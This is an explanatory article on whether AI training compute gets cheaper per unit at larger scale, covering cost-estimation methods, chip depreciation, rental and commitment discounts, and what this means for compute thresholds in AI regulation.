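# Economies of Scale in AI Training Compute and the Design of Compute Governance Metrics

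## What are economies of scale in training compute?

An economy of scale is a fall in the cost per unit of something as its quantity increases. Compute is the computing work that developers pay for to build artificial intelligence (AI) models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced systems that produce text) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If compute costs less per unit in larger quantities, the richest developers have an advantage beyond their money, and rules that count compute may give a distorted picture of what a project costs. Neither concern arises if the unit cost is the same at every scale.

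### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. Training sets the parameters. The computer feeds the model a piece of data, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A training run repeats these steps on one piece of data after another, usually on thousands of chips at once for weeks or months.

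Before releasing a model, developers make many runs, including small experiments and failed attempts. The final training run produces the released model. Using the model afterwards, called inference, also takes compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that most AI compute went to inference, even though one training run takes vastly more compute than one answer to a user.

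One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas FLOP/s measures speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI legislation, would therefore need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 such chips running nonstop for a year. A newer chip would finish sooner, but the number of FLOP would stay the same, so FLOP are a better measure than chip-weeks.

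### Why governments count compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. A big cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power; 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. An inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, but there is no comparable way to measure talent.

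The supply of AI chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that the Dutch company ASML was still the only maker of these machines, and that Nvidia held nine-tenths of the market for AI graphics processors, the type of chip that does most training. Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated but becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These percentages are approximate because the estimate misses some owners and converts different chips into one unit by their rated speeds.

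Heim and Koessler give three reasons to watch the training compute of a particular model. A developer can calculate it before the run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company can check it without seeing the design or the data. More training compute also tends to go with a more capable model. However, compute correlates only loosely with the model's error on its training task, as does error with capability, and capability with risk. They want compute to serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

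The last item on their list, and the relevant one here, is that training compute tracks cost, so a threshold set at a high number of FLOP leaves start-ups and university groups alone. They illustrate this with a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. The tenfold increase in cost is an assumption, because they apply one rental price, $1.80 an hour for an H100, to runs of every size. If there are economies of scale in training compute, the second figure is too high relative to the first.

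### Average cost, marginal cost and the scale exponent

Average cost is total cost divided by quantity, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. OpenStax's textbook chapter *7.5 Costs in the Long Run* gives an example with alarm clocks: a small factory makes 1,000 clocks at $12 each, a medium one makes 2,000 at $8, and a large one makes 5,000 at $4. Going from 1,000 clocks to 2,000 raises the total cost from $12,000 to $16,000, or $4 for each extra clock, while the average is still $8. As long as extra units cost less than the average, they lower the average, and the factory has economies of scale. If extra units cost the same as the average, there are constant returns to scale. If they cost more, there are diseconomies of scale, which OpenStax attributes mainly to the difficulty of managing something very large.

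For training, the quantity is compute, and the average cost, or unit cost, is dollars per operation that contributes to the trained model. Unit cost therefore rises if a machine fails and the developer has to repeat a day's work, because the developer pays for the lost day too.

A simple formula ties cost to quantity:

cost = k × compute^β

Here k sets the general price level at a given date, and β, the scale exponent, describes how cost changes with compute. Dividing both sides by compute gives a unit cost of k × compute^(β − 1), which falls as compute rises if β is below 1 and stays at k if β is exactly 1. Marginal cost is β times unit cost, so with β = 0.9 the next FLOP costs 90% of the average FLOP so far.

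Even an exponent close to 1 can save a lot of money on large training runs. If β = 0.9, a value chosen for illustration, a run ten times larger costs 10^0.9, or about 7.9, times as much. If the smaller run costs $10 million, the larger one costs about $79 million, rather than the $100 million it would cost without economies of scale. Each FLOP in the larger run costs about 21% less. A run a hundred times larger than the first costs about 63 times as much, and each FLOP costs about 37% less.

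| Scale exponent β | Cost of a run ten times larger | Change in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | down 60% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | down 21% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | none |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | up 26% |

The 0.6 in the top row comes from chemical engineering, where engineers have long assumed that a plant's cost rises as roughly the 0.6 power of its capacity. Moore (1959), in *Economies of Scale*, examined this rule alongside evidence from metal processing, chemicals and minerals. Geometry explains part of it. In the OpenStax chapter's example, an 8-inch pipe takes twice the material of a 4-inch pipe but carries four times the volume. Compute has no obvious counterpart, because ten thousand chips contain ten times the silicon of one thousand, so any saving has to come from something other than the chips' material.

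A single β is convenient, but it can mislead because it assumes the same percentage saving at every tenfold increase in scale. The textbook average cost curve falls, flattens and then rises. On such a curve, β starts below 1 and ends above it, so an estimate from small training runs is a poor guide to very large ones.

The other question is whether "compute" in the formula means the compute in one training run or the total that a company buys. OpenStax similarly distinguishes one big factory from one firm with four smaller factories. The difference is large for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If a developer gets a lower price per hour by signing for a very large block of chips, it can use those hours for one giant run or five hundred small ones at the same hourly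 price. The discount is an economy of scale for the buyer, but it gives the buyer no reason to prefer the giant run.

### Four things that share a name

People who write about AI use "economies of scale" and similar phrases for four different things. Here it means that compute is cheaper for larger buyers or larger training runs at a given date. For example, someone who wants 10^26 FLOP this month pays less per FLOP than someone who wants 10^24.

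Compute also gets cheaper for everyone as time passes. Epoch AI's dashboard has the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips growing by 49% a year since 2023. A university group benefits from that as much as a giant company does, if it buys the same chips. The two effects are easy to mix up, since training runs have grown over the very years in which chips have improved. The same dashboard has training compute growing 5 times a year and training cost 3.5 times. Put those two numbers into the formula as if they described a single date, and β comes out at about 0.78, which would be a large economy of scale. But chips that improve by 49% a year would by themselves turn 5 times the compute into about 3.4 times the cost, with no discount for size anywhere. (The growth rates cover different periods, so this arithmetic cannot fix the true β either.)

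The terminology adds to the confusion. A 2013 Santa Fe Institute news item about research on the costs of 62 technologies said that Moore's law and Wright's law each suggest "a slightly different economy of scale". Moore's law relates cost to time and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, but neither includes the size of a single customer's order.

Larger models also tend to be more capable. This affects how much a FLOP achieves, while the price of a FLOP can stay the same. In an essay on training a model once and deploying many copies, Epoch AI uses a simple economic model in which output is proportional to I × T^c, where T is training compute, I is inference compute, and c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. With c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. Epoch AI correctly calls this increasing returns to scale, but it doesn't involve cheaper compute. How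 far such returns hold for actual models is contested.

Finally, a developer can spread one training cost over many users. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, mean this when they find large economies of scale in foundation models, the big general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own uses. Training costs a lot and each further use costs little, so the average cost of a use falls as use grows. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the phrase in the same sense. This fits the textbook definition of an economy of scale, but the unit is an answer to a user. A $70 million run adds 7 cents to the cost of each answer if the model produces a billion answers and 0.7 cents if it produces ten billion, but the run itself costs $70 million in both cases.

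Large runs can be worthwhile even if β is exactly 1, or somewhat above it, because larger models are more capable and developers can spread the cost over many users. At Heim and Koessler's proportional prices, moving from the $7 million run to the $70 million run costs any developer another $63 million. That is $0.63 per user for a developer with 100 million users and $63 per user for one with 1 million. If the better model is worth $5 to each user, only the larger developer has reason to move up, even though both pay the same price for compute. Large runs by rich companies are therefore weak evidence that those companies get cheaper compute, and inferring β from the size of the runs assumes the conclusion.

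Once these four concepts are distinguished, two questions remain. Does the unit cost of training compute fall with scale at a given point in time? If so, should the metrics that governments use correct for it?

Even if training compute has economies of scale, how much they matter for a legal threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Suppose cost grows as compute to the power β = 0.9, starting from Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs about $56 million, instead of the $70 million it would cost if cost were proportional to compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers this run, but a threshold of $70 million, set by assuming proportional cost, does not. If the purpose is to find capable models, the developer's discount is irrelevant because it doesn't change the computation. If the purpose is to spare developers with little money, what they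 actually paid matters a great deal.

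## How is the cost of a training run estimated?

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost them, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. Heim and Koessler, for example, worked from an hourly rental price for hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used that method and two others. One adds the cost of electricity to the value the developer's own hardware loses during the run. The other covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff.

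All of these methods start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If the developer doesn't report them, an estimator can divide the training compute by the speed the chips achieved, which is well below their rated speed. When the BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open language model, each A100 averaged about 150 trillion operations a second, 48% of its rated 312 trillion. An error in the assumed speed throws off the cost estimate by the same factor. Cottier and colleagues put the uncertainty in chip-hours at about a factor of three.

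### Owned hardware and electricity

A developer that buys chips for a training run still has them afterwards, but they are worth less, mainly because newer chips offer more performance for the money. The amortised cost is the value lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues calculate it in two steps:

start value per chip = purchase price per chip ÷ 10^(r × age in years)

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

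The purchase price per chip includes the rest of the server and the network that links the servers. Cottier and colleagues typically multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 for the server and then by 1.23 for the network. Epoch AI's 2025 price for a bare H100 is $26,000, which comes to about $52,000 with both included. Age is the time between the hardware becoming available and the start of the run.

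The depreciation rate, r, is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Cottier and colleagues set it at 0.14, the rate at which graphics processors had been improving in performance per dollar. Because 10^0.14 is 1.38, a buyer who waits a year gets 1.38 times the performance for the same money, so a year-old chip is worth 1/1.38, or 72%, of its original price. Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. Multiplying r by ln 10 (about 2.3) converts it to a proportional rate, here 0.32 a year. The formula is approximate because it assumes a chip loses the same amount of value each month. It gives a loss of 32% for a year-long run, compared with an exact figure of 28%, but the difference is small for a run of a few months.

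Electricity has its own formula:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × PUE × chip-hours

A chip's rated power here includes its share of the server's power. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Nvidia hardware averages 75% of its rated power during training. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, so it accounts for cooling and power distribution. Cottier and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else.

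Suppose a developer buys 10,000 new chips at an all-in price of $50,000 each, close to the H100 figure above, and trains on them for 90 days. The hardware costs $500 million. The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 2,470 chip-years, so the amortised hardware cost is $50,000 × 2,470 × 0.32, or about $40 million. If each chip and its share of the server have a rated power of 1.4 kilowatts, the PUE is 1.1 and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the run uses about 25 gigawatt-hours, which adds $2 million.

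The $500 million matters to a developer that has to raise the money and to anyone assessing who can afford to enter the market. The $42 million is what the run used up, and the chips can be used for other work for years afterward. Journalists often report a model's "cost" without specifying which figure they mean, and here the two differ by a factor of 12.

### How fast chips lose value

The weakest input is r. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, or about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Using that value for r raises the hypothetical run's hardware cost from $40 million to $48 million, even though the chips, their purchase price and the work are the same.

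Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, so it includes the older rate of 38%, and the extra $8 million is within the uncertainty. The average also hides a lot of variation. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over spending. The formula gives very different answers if r follows those swings:

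| Assumption about depreciation | Hardware cost of the invented run |
|---|---|
| Price-performance grows 6% a year (2023 to mid-2024) | $7 million |
| Equal yearly write-offs over six years | $21 million |
| r = 0.14 (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million |
| r = 0.17 (Epoch AI, average since 2023) | $48 million |
| Price-performance doubles each year (mid-2024 to end of 2025) | $85 million |

Cost estimates for real runs are less sensitive to r than this, because the chips are usually not new. With a higher r, the run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but the chips were also worth less when the run began. If the chips in the invented run were a year old, the two middle estimates would be $29 million and $33 million, and at nearly three years old they would be equal. Cottier and colleagues found the same partial cancelling: lowering r to 0.10 cut their estimates by 15% on average,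 and raising it to 0.18 added 10%.

Second-hand prices can be used to check the rate r. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on discarded graphics cards, collected eBay listings up to March 2026. An A100 had lost 84% of its price since 2020, close to the 85% that the formula predicts with r at 0.14. The older V100 had lost more than 99%, falling to $60, while the formula predicts a loss of about 92%. These prices are consistent with chips losing value faster as they age, so a constant rate probably overstates the cost of runs on new chips and understates the cost of runs on old ones.

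Investors also disagree about how quickly AI chips should be depreciated. Fortune (2025) reported a warning by Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by spreading it over too many years. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) came closer to Burry's view, because it found that resale prices would not support useful lives of five to six years. Anyone who buys a used H100 needs a data centre to put it in, and most companies that have one would be selling chips themselves.

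But chip rents rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents rose 35% during the year and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Rents for every chip in the analysis were at least 9% higher than equal write-offs over six years would imply. When rents rise, amortised cost becomes a poor measure of what a run costs its developer, who could have rented the chips out for more.

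### Rental prices

The rental method needs only one multiplication:

training cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The difficulty with estimating cost from rental prices is choosing which price to use. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that actual prices could be well below the published ones, so by default they used the published rate for a three-year commitment, even for short runs. Their rental estimates were still about twice their owned-hardware estimates, on average. Frontier developers mostly own their chips or have private deals, and a rental price also has to cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues therefore trust rental prices for estimating how fast costs grow, but prefer the owned-hardware method for the cost of a particular model.

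The gap between the two methods varies with the rental price. At $2 an hour, about the going rate for an H100 in 2024, the hypothetical run would cost $43 million to rent, almost the same as the $42 million on owned hardware. Epoch AI estimated that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. It put the cost at $490 million using either rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour or depreciation plus electricity.

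Rental prices also depend on the type of contract and the month. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Grok 4's chip-hours would cost about $420 million at the first price and $580 million at the second. On-demand rental, which requires no commitment, can cost far more. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compares the costs of renting and buying Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that costs about $3 million. At on-demand prices in October 2025, renting one rack for a year cost well over what it would cost to buy the rack and run it for that year. Under the amortisation formula, a year's use of a new rack costs about a third of its purchase price.

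Comparing a small developer's on-demand bill with a large company's amortised cost will show a big gap in unit cost, but much of that gap comes from the difference between renting by the hour and owning. Testing whether size itself makes compute cheaper requires comparing buyers on the same kind of contract.

### The whole cost of development

Developing a model costs more than its final training run. For four models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of development compute and research staff. To account for development compute, they multiplied the final run's compute by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a range of 1.2 to 4, based on a few developers' reports of their experiments and failures.

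Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, their annual pay and the length of the project. Median pay, including company stock and overheads, was $330,000 a year. The share of time is mostly guesswork, because the main source is the list of contributors on the model's paper. Google listed 941 people for Gemini, and Cottier and colleagues assumed 428 of them had spent only about 1% of their time on it.

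In the invented run, the factor of 2.2 raises the compute cost from $42 million to about $92 million. If 300 people spent 40% of their time on the model for a year and a half at the median pay, staff would add $59 million, or 39% of the total of about $150 million. For the four real models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff made up 29–49% of the cost, hardware 47–64% and electricity 2–6%.

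The full-development method also helps explain why two cost figures for GPT-4 differ. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at "more than" $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortised cost of $40 million for the final run, but they put the hardware cost over the model's whole development at $90 million, and staff and electricity take that past $100 million. Altman may have meant this larger total, though he didn't say what his figure covered.

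Two open models allow a more direct comparison. Meta's training log for OPT-175B gives a rate of $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million for the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million for rented hardware and $0.7 million for owned hardware. For BLOOM, the project's budget and energy use imply about $1.2 million for the final run, which is between their rental estimate of $2 million and their owned-hardware estimate of $0.8 million. The estimates for these two small models from 2022 were therefore off by about 25% to 65%. For models trained on graphics processors, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their central figure for amortised cost, which would put GPT-4's final run between $12 million and $160 million.

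### Growth in training costs

Trends are more reliable than single estimates, because an error that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, the factor was 2.5. Changing the depreciation rate, even to 0.3, made little difference. They projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

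The cost of buying the hardware grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year, from a much higher level. The chips, servers and network for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, 20 times the amortised cost of the run.

Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, has continued the series. Its page on large-scale models still lists a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, while its 2026 dashboard lists 3.5 times. Over three years, the lower rate multiplies cost by 14 and the higher one by 43. Cost grew roughly threefold a year from GPT-4 ($40 million, March 2023) to Grok 4 (about $500 million, July 2025).

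Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Estimates for other recent models are much vaguer. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and the three high values $1.2 billion, although all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Willison (2025) relays Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and used less than 10^26 FLOP.

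Outsiders now have less data for estimating the cost of a training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models. Company-level spending is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing fourfold a year. That total includes serving customers as well as training, so it can't be converted into the cost of a model.

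The same page has an estimate of $38 billion for building a one-gigawatt AI data centre, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The amortisation method includes networking and electricity, which are part of the other 40%, but leaves out the building and its power and cooling equipment. It therefore somewhat understates the full cost of a run on owned hardware.

### Constant returns by assumption

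Since these estimates cover models of very different sizes, it is tempting to look for economies of scale in them. Epoch AI's table, in 2023 dollars, includes these five:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | Cost per 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $19 million |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $10 million | $10 million |
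| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $13 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $10 million |

The estimators never allowed the price of a chip to depend on how many the developer bought, so neither of these comparisons is evidence about the scale exponent β. Gemini Ultra used more compute than Llama 3.1-405B and cost less, as it would with a strong economy of scale, but the main reason is probably that Google trained Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. Google didn't sell TPUs at the time, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the company's cost for each one, which they put at about $5,000. Grok 4 used 50 times the compute of Inflection-2 and cost 50 times as much, which would imply an exponent of exactly 1.

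Cottier and colleagues use one purchase price for each type of chip, the earliest they could find, whether the developer bought 500 or 50,000. They also set networking at 19% of the hardware cost for every cluster, although the estimate they relied on was 20% for clusters of 4,096 chips or more. They did this for simplicity and noted that the real share varies with a cluster's size and design. Their rental estimates don't adjust the rate for quantity either. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language summary, describes cloud companies as charging a flat rate per chip-hour. Epoch AI's price-performance series also uses one representative price per chip, though Epoch AI acknowledges that actual prices vary with purchase volume.

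For a given chip, date and achieved speed, estimated cost is proportional to compute. If the developer in the invented run used 20,000 chips instead of 10,000, the estimate would double from $42 million to $84 million, even if the chip maker had given a 10% discount on the larger order. The calculation therefore assumes a β of 1.

Scale can affect a cost estimate through chip-hours. If a large run loses more time to breakdowns and the developer reports how long it took, the estimate includes the lost time. But estimators often have to calculate chip-hours from FLOP and an assumed speed, which leaves this effect out. Staff costs in the full-development method don't have to rise in proportion to compute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware cost over the whole of development rose about 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million, while the number of listed contributors rose about 11-fold, from 25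 to 284. Cottier and colleagues found little change in the staff share of cost between the two, but they warn against extrapolating from a sample of only four models.

Even if the estimates did not use fixed prices, they would be too rough to detect economies of scale. Errors of a factor of three or more in the estimates for single models would hide the 21% saving implied by a β of 0.9. Testing for economies of scale requires the prices that large and small buyers paid for the same chips, on the same terms, in the same month.

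## What makes compute cheaper in larger quantities?

Sellers keep most of the prices needed for that test private. Nvidia publishes no price list for its data-centre chips, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor that compiles chip price guides. Outsiders infer prices from quotes, which vary with the reseller, the region and the size of the order. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, tells customers of Nvidia's cloud service that they can push for volume discounts, but gives no percentages. Most available figures come from vendors and analysts with commercial interests.

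### Bulk discounts

Prices for very small orders are the easiest to find. *DumpsterCluster* used a British retailer's quote of $600,000 for a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, or $75,000 a chip including network hardware. The 72-chip NVL72 rack costs about $3 million, or about $42,000 a chip. That is 44% less, but the rack is a different product and the two prices come from different sources, so quantity may explain little of the gap.

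Rental prices allow a closer comparison. According to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, the B200 rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in privately negotiated deals in April 2026, 27% below the listed rate of $5.24. The newer B300 averaged $4.03 in private deals, 22% below its listed rate of $5.20. Compute Desk, which sells price data, describes the private deals as the larger ones, but it doesn't sort them by contract length, so part of the discount may be for longer contracts rather than larger orders. The averages are also noisy. Which of the two chips was more expensive changed four times in two months.

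If the whole 27% discount came from size, the scale exponent β would depend on how much larger the private deals were, which Compute Desk doesn't report. β would be 0.86 if they were ten times larger than a deal at the listed rate, 0.93 if a hundred times larger, and 0.95 if a thousand times larger. The true figure is probably closer to 1, because some of the discount must be for contract length. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip market, subtracts discounts for length and volume together when it calculates the real price of a cluster.

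Discounts on network equipment are even harder to find. The retailer's quote includes networking without pricing it separately.

### Long commitments

Contract length has a much clearer effect on price. Google rents out its TPUs by the hour and charges less to customers who commit for one or three years. The v5p and v5e prices in this table come from a 2024 Google Cloud price list. Spheron, a GPU (graphics processor) rental company, relayed the prices for the newer Trillium chip, and Redress Compliance relayed those for Ironwood, which is newer still.

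| Chip | No commitment, per hour | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $1.20 | $0.84 | $0.54 |
| TPU v5p | $4.20 | $2.94 | $1.89 |
| Trillium | $2.70 | $1.89 | $1.22 |
| Ironwood | $12.00 | $8.40 | $5.40 |

The discount is 30% for one year and 55% for three years on every chip. heise online's *KI-Chips* reported higher Trillium prices in Amsterdam, but the same 30% discount for one year. These published rates are per chip-hour and don't depend on how many chips the customer rents. Renting one v5p for three years uses 26,280 chip-hours and costs about $50,000, while renting 1,095 of them for one day uses the same number of chip-hours and costs about $110,000. A large training run is more like the second case, because it needs many chips for a short time.

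A committed customer also pays for the hours when the chips sit idle. According to Spheron, a reservation saves money only if the customer uses the chips for more than (1 − discount) of the time, so a 30% discount requires more than 70% use and a 55% discount more than 45%. A 90-day run fills only 25% of a year. For each v5p, the run costs about $9,100 without a commitment and about $25,800 with a one-year one, so a developer that makes one such run a year is better off paying the higher hourly price. If it did commit, it could sublet the idle chips, which SemiAnalysis has heard of renters doing during the 2026 shortage. A large company can keep the chips busy itself because it has other models to train and customers to serve.

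Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid for compute under both short-term and multi-year contracts in the third quarter of 2026. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but that quarter customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026) quotes the statement, which gives no percentage, from the amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Company size can't explain the difference because the buyer was the same in both cases.

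Part of a commitment discount is payment for taking on risk. If chip prices fall or customers don't come, the committed buyer loses money and the seller doesn't. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that a draft of Anthropic's filing described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a company that buys for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold goes bankrupt. Allowing for the risk of such losses, a buyer can therefore expect to save less than the 55% on Google's price list.

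Buyers also sign long contracts to secure access to chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that suppliers can demand such contracts in exchange for access. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some were paying Amazon $14 an hour for spare B200s, almost four times the average in Compute Desk's private deals. A small developer without a contract could have to pay that price or go without chips.

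### Owning hardware and spreading fixed costs

A developer that owns its chips avoids a cloud company's profit margin, but it has to find a building, a power connection and people to keep the machines running. Some of these costs barely change with the number of chips, so unit cost falls as the owner adds more:

cost per chip = v + F ÷ Q

Here v is the cost each chip adds, F is the fixed cost and Q is the number of chips. The saving shrinks quickly as Q grows. Take the $50,000 chips from the hypothetical run in the last section, each of which loses about $16,000 of value in a year and uses about $800 of electricity. Suppose 100 people run the site at a yearly cost of $330,000 each, or $33 million in total. With 10,000 chips, the staff add $3,300 to the yearly cost of each chip, for a total of $20,100. If the same 100 people could run 100,000 chips, the total would be about $17,100 per chip,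 which is 15% less and implies a β of about 0.93. Going from 100,000 chips to a million would save less than 2% more. These figures overstate the saving, since a site with ten times the chips would need at least some extra staff.

Little public evidence shows how the construction cost per megawatt of a data centre changes with its size. IntuitionLabs puts this cost at $20 million or more for AI data centres, against $7–12 million for conventional ones. It also cites a model in which a fully built campus costs $45–55 million per megawatt. The campus figure is presumably higher because it includes the chips, so it isn't evidence that bigger sites cost more per megawatt. A comparison of small and large AI sites built at the same time is missing.

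The largest clouds charge more than smaller specialist ones. If size cut costs a lot and sellers passed the saving on, they would charge less. According to a SemiAnalysis calculator, a cluster of 5,184 GPUs costs about $5.5 million a month from a highly rated specialist cloud and about $1.45 million (26%) more from a hyperscaler, one of the giant general-purpose clouds. For an H100 rented without a commitment, IntuitionLabs cites median prices of $4.17 an hour at specialist clouds and $7.89 at hyperscalers. These figures are prices, however, and hyperscalers may have lower costs and simply charge more.

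### Designing chips

Designing a chip also has a large fixed cost. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Suppose a design costs $1 billion and each chip then costs $5,000 to make, which is close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate of what a TPU cost Google. A company that makes 100,000 chips spends an average of $15,000 on each, and one that makes two million spends $5,500. Since β is marginal cost divided by average cost, it is 0.33 for the smaller company and 0.91 for the larger one. A company has to be very large before designing a chip is worthwhile, but once it makes millions of them, further growth reduces its cost per chip only slightly.

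Google can also spread the design cost of its TPUs over other companies' purchases. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reported that Google has moved to separate chips for training and inference, so it has two designs to pay for. The article also reported that Anthropic is the main outside customer, with a deal that grows to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic can therefore train on TPUs without paying to design its own chip.

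Independent figures for the saving are scarce. On its page *Tensor Processing Units*, Google Cloud advertises 80% better performance per dollar for its new inference chip, the TPU 8i, but it is comparing the chip with its own earlier ones, and the figure concerns answering users rather than training. Spheron reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour for Ironwood, 70% below the three-year price that Redress Compliance lists. The 70% is uncertain because SemiAnalysis inferred Anthropic's price from the deal's total value and the number of chips, and Spheron says Ironwood has no public price. If it is right, and if Anthropic's order was 10,000 times larger than a typical three-year customer's (a number chosen for illustration), β would be about 0.87. Even a large discount leaves β fairly close to 1 if getting it requires an order thousands of times larger.

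### Borrowing

The amortised cost in the last section left out interest. Buying the hypothetical run's hardware for $500 million and holding it for 90 days costs about $10.5 million in interest at 8.5% a year and about $6.2 million at 5%. Borrowing at the lower rate therefore saves $4.3 million, about 10% of the $42 million that the run otherwise cost.

Being large doesn't guarantee cheap credit. The 8.5% is roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, while the 5% is an invented rate for a safer borrower. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Its suppliers help it get around this. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and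 Broadcom announced another for $63 billion in October 2026.

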